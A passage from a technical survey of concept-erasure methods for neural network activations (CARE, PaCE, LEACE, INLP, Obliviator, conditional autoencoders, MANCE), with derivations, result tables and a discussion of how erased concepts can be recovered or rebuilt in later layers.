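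CARE records the same kind of vector for a few concepts to be retained, six by default, and computes their second-moment matrix R. It then deletes the direction

d = (R + γI)⁻¹t

instead of t. As γ grows, d turns toward t and CARE becomes plain erasure. As γ approaches 0, d turns toward the part of t that is perpendicular to all the retained vectors. Deleting that part leaves the retained vectors, and every combination of them, exactly as they were. But it also leaves the target with everything it shares with them.

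CARE's formula is equivalent to applying a conceptor complement to t. If C is a conceptor fitted to the retained concepts, then I − C = α⁻²(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, so setting γ = α⁻² makes d proportional to (I − C)t. CARE thus uses a graded filter to choose a direction and then deletes that direction, except that a gate weakens the edit for vectors unlike t.

In the results for erasing Bruce Lee, changing γ seems to cause an abrupt shift between preservation and erasure, although Upman and colleagues describe it as a gradual control. The middle column gives a score for how well the images match his name, which was about 31 for the unedited model in the main experiment. The last column gives the distance between images of Tom Cruise before and after the edit. Lower is better in both.

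| γ | Match to "Bruce Lee" | Change to Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (AdaVD) | 18.95 | 11.72 |
| 1 | 17.65 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 17.27 | 7.56 |
| 0.2 | 17.19 | 6.53 |
| 0.1 | 30.01 | 4.42 |
| 0.05 | 29.99 | 4.09 |

Lowering γ to 0.2 improved preservation and slightly improved erasure. At 0.1, erasure failed almost completely. Upman and colleagues chose 0.2 for celebrities, the lowest tested value at which erasure still worked. The safe range may differ for other targets.

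The choice of retained concepts also matters. When they were closely related to Bruce Lee, his score rose from 17.2 to 22.9, presumably because they contained much of what sets him apart. That doesn't explain why the change to Tom Cruise also grew, from 6.5 to 10.0.

In the main experiments, CARE usually changed other concepts less than AdaVD did. After erasing Snoopy, the distance for Mickey Mouse was 4.4 with CARE and 5.7 with AdaVD. But CARE did worse on a second measure, reported in the appendix, of how well images match their prompts. Mickey Mouse scored 23.9 with CARE, compared with 26.5 both before the edit and after AdaVD. SpongeBob's score fell from 27.3 to 22.7 with CARE. These scores, which Upman and colleagues treat as secondary, suggest that CARE weakened some of the characters it should have preserved.

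*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) protects concepts with hard projections only. The method subtracts the retained directions from the set to be deleted, then projects out what is left. Next, it searches for an input that still produces the target, removes the retained part of that input's direction, and adds the remainder to the deleted set if the remainder is large enough. It repeats this several times. The method cannot remove any trace of the target that lies inside the retained subspace.

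### Splitting an activation into many concepts

Deleting a concept's direction removes everything along it, including the contributions of other concepts. Suppose "red" points along (1, 0) and "apple" along (0.6, 0.8), and "red apple" is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Deleting the red direction leaves (0, 0.8), so the apple vector loses 36% of its squared length. If we instead split the activation into one unit of red and one of apple, we can subtract the red and keep the full apple vector, (0.6, 0.8).

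Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *PaCE*, apply this idea with a dictionary of 40,000 concepts:

1. GPT-4 writes about 30 short texts for each concept, and the model's activations on them give the concept a direction.
2. For a given goal, such as reducing toxicity, GPT-4 sorts the concepts into benign and undesirable.
3. At run time, the method writes each activation as a weighted sum of concept directions plus a remainder.
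4. It sets the weights of the undesirable concepts to zero and adds everything else back together.

The dictionary has far more directions than the activations have dimensions, so each activation can be decomposed in infinitely many ways. PaCE adds a penalty that favours decompositions with few nonzero weights. If the dictionary contains only undesirable directions and there is no penalty, PaCE reduces to ordinary orthogonal projection.

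The method also reduces to a graded edit when it uses a single direction and penalizes that direction's squared weight. It then subtracts a fixed fraction of the activation's component along the direction. Luo and colleagues equate this case with subtracting a steering vector, but the amount subtracted here varies with the activation, while a steering vector has the same length for every activation.

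PaCE does not guarantee that the concept is gone. In the example, the edited activation still has a component of 0.6 along the red direction, because the apple direction has one. A probe that reads the red direction could still respond to that component.

Luo and colleagues tested PaCE on prompts that had made LLaMA-2 chat models give unsafe answers. The table shows the safety score for the physical-harm category and the accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with harmless questions.

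| Edit | Safety, 7B | MMLU, 7B | Safety, 13B | MMLU, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 43.4% | 13.6% | 54.9% |
| Subtract a steering vector | 60.7% | 29.0% | 47.4% | 51.6% |
| Orthogonal projection | 74.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 52.9% |
| PaCE | 80.8% | 37.1% | 99.3% | 54.1% |

PaCE lowered MMLU scores the least of the three edits, although the smaller model still lost six points. The safety comparison is less clear, because PaCE removed 50 concepts while the projection deleted a single direction for "harmful". When Luo and colleagues added PaCE's components one at a time, removing the top 50 concepts produced the largest gain in safety, from 65.1% to 76.5%. An earlier step, decomposing activations over 10,000 concepts, raised safety from 50.2% to 57.6%.

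### What a fair comparison needs

Any adjustable method does little damage if it removes little of the target concept. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the methods to suppress the target equally, or to make edits of equal size, before measuring the damage.

In the running example, the conceptor complement at α = 1 leaves 40% of the distance between the class means with an edit of size 1.94, while a partial LEACE edit leaves the same 40% with an edit of size 0.55. If both edits have size 1.5, LEACE removes the whole distance and the complement leaves 48% of it. The example is unfavorable to conceptors, but matching the edits on remaining distance or on size makes their figures comparable.

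When comparing graded and hard removal, the model's behaviour and the remaining distance between the class means are better measures of suppression than the accuracy of a new linear probe. The probe can undo any shrinking, so its accuracy can miss the effect of graded removal.

Damage tests need to cover abilities close to the removed concept as well as general ability. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a study of erasing knowledge from language models, tests accuracy on the erased topic, on similar topics and on MMLU, along with fluency and instruction-following. It divides each score by its value before the edit and combines the results with a harmonic mean, so one very poor result pulls down the combined score. It uses both multiple-choice and open questions because a model may be able to select a correct answer that it can no longer generate. A combined score can hide which ability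 suffered, so the separate results are worth publishing too.

Few studies directly compare even the established methods. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) evaluates five ways of estimating a concept's subspace, including LEACE, and notes that nobody had compared them directly before.

Random controls should match the edit in size as well as in the number of directions. Deleting 17 random directions from LLaMA-7B's 4,096 dimensions removes 0.4% of the variance on average, and the part-of-speech directions probably account for more than that. For a conceptor, one control assigns the same multipliers to random perpendicular directions and adjusts the strength until the edit sizes match. A stricter control uses the complement of a conceptor fitted to neutral text at the same layer. This control also suppresses high-variance directions, so if the concept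 edit reduces the target behaviour more than the control does, the difference is more likely to come from the concept itself.

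## Whether a removed concept can be recovered

A conceptor complement shrinks a concept without destroying it, so in principle a new linear probe can recover it fully. LEACE and INLP destroy information, but new probes, especially nonlinear ones, can still beat chance after either. Methods designed to defeat nonlinear probes bring probe accuracy closer to chance, but they usually remove more of the other information, and some are hard to use inside a running language model.

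### Undoing a conceptor complement

Suppose an edit measures activations from a reference point c and applies a conceptor complement with a gain of 1:

h′ = c + (I − C)(h − c).

Since C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, the complement equals α⁻²(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, and its inverse is

(I − C)⁻¹ = I + α²R.

The inverse exists at every finite aperture, because the multipliers 1/(1 + α²λ) are never zero. Now take any linear probe with the score wᵀh + b. Substituting h = c + (I + α²R)(h′ − c) gives

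wᵀh + b = w′ᵀh′ + b′, with w′ = (I + α²R)w and b′ = b + (w − w′)ᵀc.

A probe with weights w′ and constant b′ therefore gives every edited activation exactly the score that the old probe gave the original activation. In the running example at α = 10, the filter leaves at most 1% of any component, yet the weights (302, −1) reproduce the original score 2x₁ − x₂.

A nonlinear probe can also first apply the inverse, so the filter hides nothing from it either. Applying several complements in a row doesn't hide the concept, because a probe can invert their product.

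### Noise, precision and frozen layers

The proof assumes that the probe receives the edited activations exactly and can use weights of any size. Noise added after the filter breaks the first assumption, and the large weights needed to restore the concept also amplify that noise. The table shows the best accuracy a linear probe can reach in the running example, without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.01 in each coordinate.

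| Aperture α | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 92% | 74% |
| 100 | 92% | 50% |

At a very wide aperture, rounding can similarly turn a graded filter into a hard one by accident. Language models often store numbers in bfloat16, a format that can represent only multiples of 1/16 near 10. If a filter shrinks all the variation in a coordinate to about 0.01 and then adds back a reference value of 10, almost every result rounds to 10.

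Regularisation penalises a probe for large weights. If the penalty is the squared length of the weight vector, shrinking activations along a direction to a tenth of their size has the same effect as making the penalty along that direction 100 times as large. Whitening the edited activations before training the probe removes this extra penalty.

The difference between what a probe can learn and what the activations contain shows up in a toxicity experiment by Simai and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B. They tested an invertible affine edit that matches the mean and covariance of one class to those of the other:

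- **A frozen probe**, trained before the edit, classified 93.7% of the edited toxic states as non-toxic, up from 14.6% without the edit.
- **New probes** identified the original class 71.3% of the time, compared with 86.8% before the edit. The prompt's topic alone gives 71.4%, so the edit seemed to have removed nearly everything else.
- **New probes trained after reversing the edit** reached 84.9%.

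An attacker who knows the edit can therefore recover much more than one who has to learn its inverse from examples.

A model's later layers resemble the frozen probe, but most language models rescale activations to a standard size before each block, which partly undoes a filter that shrinks all directions about equally.

### The fresh-probe experiment

Razdan and Balamurugan trained new linear probes after several edits, using the seven traits and three models from their steering study. For each trait in each model, they used 200 activations, half from responses to instructions that elicit the trait and half from responses to opposing instructions. They fitted the edit on 120 activations, trained a regularised logistic probe on another 40 and tested it on the last 40, rotating these roles five times. The test questions never appeared in the fitting data.

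The table shows averages over all 21 combinations. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy across the two classes, so guessing scores 0.5. The relative edit size is the mean squared change divided by the total variance.

| Edit | Directions deleted | Balanced accuracy | Relative edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.893 | 0 |
| Conceptor complement | 0 | 0.893 | 0.001 |
| LEACE | 1 | 0.663 | 0.079 |
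| INLP | 1 | 0.829 | 0.079 |
| INLP | 8 | 0.724 | 0.250 |
| INLP | 20 | 0.669 | 0.551 |
| Random projection | 1 | 0.893 | 0.021 |
| Random projection | 20 | 0.891 | 0.439 |

INLP had to delete 20 directions and change the activations seven times as much as LEACE to remove the concept as well. When each method deleted one direction, the edits were the same size, but LEACE removed far more of the concept, as the theory predicts. Deleting 20 random directions changed the activations over five times as much as LEACE did but barely affected the probes, so the size of the edits doesn't explain the results.

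The result for the complement agrees with the invertibility proof but is a weak test of it. Razdan and Balamurugan used only α = 0.05, where the filter changes almost nothing, so even a probe trained before the edit would probably have scored about the same. At a much wider aperture, a regularised probe with 40 training examples might score below 0.893, even though the activations would still contain the information.

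### Why LEACE leaves traces on new data

LEACE's guarantee doesn't extend to new data, because LEACE deletes the difference between the class means in the fitting sample instead of the true difference.

The size of the resulting leak is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that there are two classes of equal size and that each varies by the same amount in all d dimensions, with a variance of 1. Let D be the true distance between the class means. With n fitting examples, the estimated difference has an error of variance 4/n in each dimension. In many dimensions, this error is almost perpendicular to the true difference, and its squared length is about E² = 4d/n. Deleting the estimated direction then leaves a distance D′ between the true means, where

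D′² = D²E²/(D² + E²).

For D² = 8, a linear probe gets 92% right before the edit, as in the running example. With 100 dimensions, the best linear probe after the edit would score as follows.

| Fitting examples | Remaining distance between the means | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.53 | 78% |
| 1,200 | 0.57 | 61% |
| 12,000 | 0.18 | 54% |

Ten times as much data reduces the remaining distance only to about a third, so the leak shrinks slowly. Mean projection leaks just as much because it deletes the same estimated direction.

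Razdan and Balamurugan had far fewer fitting examples (120) than dimensions (1,536 to 4,096), so a score of 66.3% is unsurprising. Most of the variance in real activations usually lies in a small share of those dimensions, which probably made the leak smaller. The score was 65.1% when the researchers held out instructions instead of questions, so the leak doesn't depend on which of the two is new. Their probes learned from only 40 examples, so an attacker with more data could presumably recover more.

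### Equal means can hide unequal spreads

Even with unlimited data, LEACE equalises only the class means. Suppose that after the edit, one class has mean 0 and variance 1 along some direction, while the other has mean 0 and variance 4. Values far from zero are then more likely to come from the second class. The two densities are equal where

x² = (8/3) ln 2, or |x| = 1.36.

If we guess the first class when |x| is below this value and the second class when it is above, we are right for 83% of the first class and 50% of the second, or 66% overall. Even a linear classifier with a threshold at x = 1.36 is right 58% of the time, which the guardedness theorem allows because the error rate isn't a convex loss.

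A classifier can combine evidence from several directions. If ten independent directions have the same unequal class spreads, a classifier using the sum of squares along them is right 93% of the time, even though the class means are equal along each one. A conceptor complement doesn't change this, because it scales both classes by the same factor along each of its axes.

Differences between the classes' covariances seem to account for a large part of what LEACE misses. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased sycophancy, gender and safety from the middle layer of 13 language models, using 7,200 examples to fit each erasure. After LEACE, a small neural network was still 18.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common class, averaged over nearly all of the 39 combinations of model and concept. When they also deleted the two directions along which the class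 covariances differed most, this margin fell to 8.9 points.

Stacking classifiers is another way around linear guardedness. *LEACE* notes that the probabilities from a linear classifier with several classes can leak the removed concept to a second classifier trained on them. The two classifiers together are nonlinear, even though each one looks linear.

### Matching whole distributions

Nonlinear erasure tries to make the activations statistically independent of the concept, which requires every class to have the same distribution. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* does this with an orthogonal projection, so it is still a hard method. It looks for the r dimensions in which the classes are hardest to tell apart, and deletes the rest. To compare two classes, it uses the maximum mean discrepancy:

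MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y),

where x and x′ come from one class, y and y′ come from the other, and k is a similarity score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart. With a Gaussian k, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It therefore detects unequal spreads as well as unequal means.

A lower rank r removes more. With 768-dimensional BERT activations for biographies, keeping 150 dimensions reduced a nonlinear gender probe's accuracy to 55.9%, where guessing gives 53.5%. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. This edit deleted 618 directions, compared with one for LEACE.

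The method worked better with an orthogonal version of LEACE as a first step, because approximately matching the distributions didn't fully align their means. It did less well on tweets, where a probe still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. With the nonlinear method FaRM, race accuracy was 53.7% and sentiment accuracy was 73.9%. A projection may be too restrictive if a concept lies along a curved surface, because deleting the concept then requires removing many dimensions.

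### Erasing with a trained encoder

Earlier kernel methods mapped activations into a larger space of nonlinear features and erased the concept linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops a linear probe in that space from recovering the concept, but a probe that is nonlinear in the same features still can. Their method, Obliviator, trains a neural network to produce a new representation that depends as little as possible on the concept.

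Obliviator measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It is a nonlinear counterpart of the covariance matrix Σ_xz, and sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the label. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two are independent. Each round has two steps:

1. Train an encoder to reduce the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping a high HSIC with the original activations, the previous round's output and, if available, the task labels.
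2. Find functions of the output that covary strongly with the information to be kept but not with the concept, and pass them to the next round.

The weights on these goals and the number of rounds control how strong the erasure is. Akbari and colleagues measured gender or race accuracy after every round and continued until it was close to chance. In their main comparisons, the best competing methods left accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Erasure did less damage when task labels were used, particularly in later rounds.

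However, Obliviator is hard to apply to a running model. Avitan and colleagues point out that its output may have a different number of dimensions from the original activations, so the model's next layer may not be able to accept it.

### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues use a simpler objective. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z = e(x), and a decoder tries to rebuild x from the code and the concept label c. Training minimises

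E‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c).

Since the decoder receives the label directly, the code doesn't need to contain it. The first term favours codes that keep everything else, and the second penalises any trace of the concept. The weight λ controls how strongly the concept is erased.

The theory assumes that the concept and a second factor u, which contains everything else, determine each activation x. It also assumes that different combinations of the two give different activations and that u is independent of the concept. If the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and the code z is independent of the concept, then z contains all of u. No other function of x that is independent of the concept can retain more information.

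This doesn't prove that training will reach such a solution, and the independence assumption rarely holds exactly; profession and gender, for instance, are correlated. Simai and colleagues simulated violations of the assumption by making part of u increasingly dependent on the concept. The concept stayed hidden throughout, but the code gradually lost the dependent part of u.

The table compares results for BERT biographies. The density-matching figures come from a different paper with different probes, and the figures for Obliviator and the autoencoder are approximate. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each configuration.

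| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | 56% | 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | 56% | 74% |

Simai and colleagues also tried to recover the removed concept from the autoencoder's codes with several kinds of probe. These included a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and a nearest-neighbour probe, which predicts the class from the most similar training examples.

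| Probe | Gender, biographies | Race, tweets labelled by mention | Race, tweets labelled by sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common class | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On the second dataset, the nearest-neighbour probe scored seven points above guessing, while the neural network scored only three points above. Testing with a single kind of probe can therefore underestimate how much of the concept can still be recovered.

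A statistical test also detected a small remaining dependence in that dataset, though the method had greatly weakened it. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never rejected independence in 20 attempts, but with samples of 5,000 it did so 13 times. At the 5% level, we would expect about one rejection in 20 attempts by chance.

The code has 512 dimensions, so the result must be decoded before it can go back into a language model. In the toxicity experiment, replacing each activation with a decoded one ruined the text. Its perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Reconstruction error alone caused similar damage. A larger, 2,048-dimensional code brought perplexity down to 10.9 and still reduced the toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.050.

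For their main generation results, Simai and colleagues instead added the difference between two decoded versions to the original activation. This keeps the text fluent, but the guarantee about the code doesn't apply to the result because it still includes the original activation.

### MANCE

MANCE edits activations in their original space and keeps their number of dimensions. It rests on the idea that natural activations occupy a small, curved region of the space, and that an edit does less damage if it stays there. In each round, MANCE does the following for every activation:

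1. Use a nonlinear probe to find the direction in which its prediction changes fastest. The method retrains this probe every eight rounds.
2. Find the nearest unedited activations and compute the main directions in which they vary.
3. Restrict the probe's direction to those main directions, giving more weight to the ones with more variation.
4. Reduce the activation's component along the result, moving no further than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

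The number of rounds and the maximum step size control the strength of the removal. The fullest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and deletes the two directions in which the class covariances differ most. Avitan and colleagues tested the methods in 119 settings, made up of the 39 combinations of language model and concept and 80 settings with images of faces.

They limited the damage that each edit could do to the accuracy of probes for other concepts. For every method, they then reported the point within that limit at which the target concept was closest to chance. With a limit of three percentage points, the language-model results were:

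| Method | Average accuracy above guessing | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 13.8 points | 7 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 points | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE alone | 2.0 points | 20 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 points | 32 of 37 |
| MANCE++ without the local restriction | 9.8 points | 11 of 30 |

When the limit was tightened to one point, MANCE++ averaged 1.6 points above chance and met the limit in only 33 of 39 settings. Its advantage over Obliviator was clearest for gender. With a five-point limit, MANCE++ reached chance in 12 of 13 models, while Obliviator reached it in none.

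These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Avitan and colleagues seem to have chosen the best point using the same test data they report the leak on. The new probe was also a small neural network, similar to the probes MANCE trains against, and they did not try other kinds.

The comparison in the last row doesn't isolate the effect of the local restriction either, because the unrestricted version also removed the limit on how far each activation could move and used one fixed step size for all activations.

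No set of probes can prove that a concept is gone. *LEACE* conjectures that it is intractable to hide a concept from every nonlinear probe while preserving other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and no practical probe would find it even before the edit.

### Rebuilding in later layers

A linear probe may fail to detect a removed concept at the edited layer but still detect it at a later layer, as happened with a galaxy's extent in the astronomy model discussed under least-squares erasure.

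This can happen when the classes have unequal spreads. In the earlier example, both classes have mean 0, so no linear probe can lower its convex loss, but their standard deviations are 1 and 2. A neural network layer can compute |x| by adding the positive parts of x and −x. The average of |x| is 0.80 in the first class and 1.60 in the second, so the means differ again after that layer and a linear probe can use the difference.

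A removed concept can also return through attention, which can copy it from token positions that were not edited. Simai and colleagues report, without giving figures, that later attention to unedited positions partly undoes an edit at an earlier block. They therefore edited the state just before the model's output.

Many models also have skip connections, which carry each activation past a block and add it to the block's output. If an edit changes the block's input after the skip connection branches off, the skip connection still carries the original activation to the next block.

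A later layer may also amplify a trace of the concept that the edit missed. To distinguish this from rebuilding the concept, researchers can train new probes immediately after the edit and at each later layer, using examples they did not use to fit the eraser. If nonlinear probes at all token positions perform at chance immediately after the edit but a linear probe at a later layer does better, researchers should also check for skip connections that bypass the edit.

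Concept scrubbing makes a removed concept harder to recover by erasing it at every layer. But each eraser is linear, so the concept can still pass between layers in a nonlinear form.

Further training is a separate risk because it lets the model's weights adapt. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes removing the neurons most associated with place names from DistilBERT, a small language model, and then retraining it. After eight rounds of retraining, neurons that responded to place names had reappeared in the middle and later layers. Editing activations differs from removing neurons, but a concept may also return if a developer continues training a model with an eraser in place. *LEACE* leaves open whether training would make linear erasers ineffective by leading the model to encode the concept nonlinearly.
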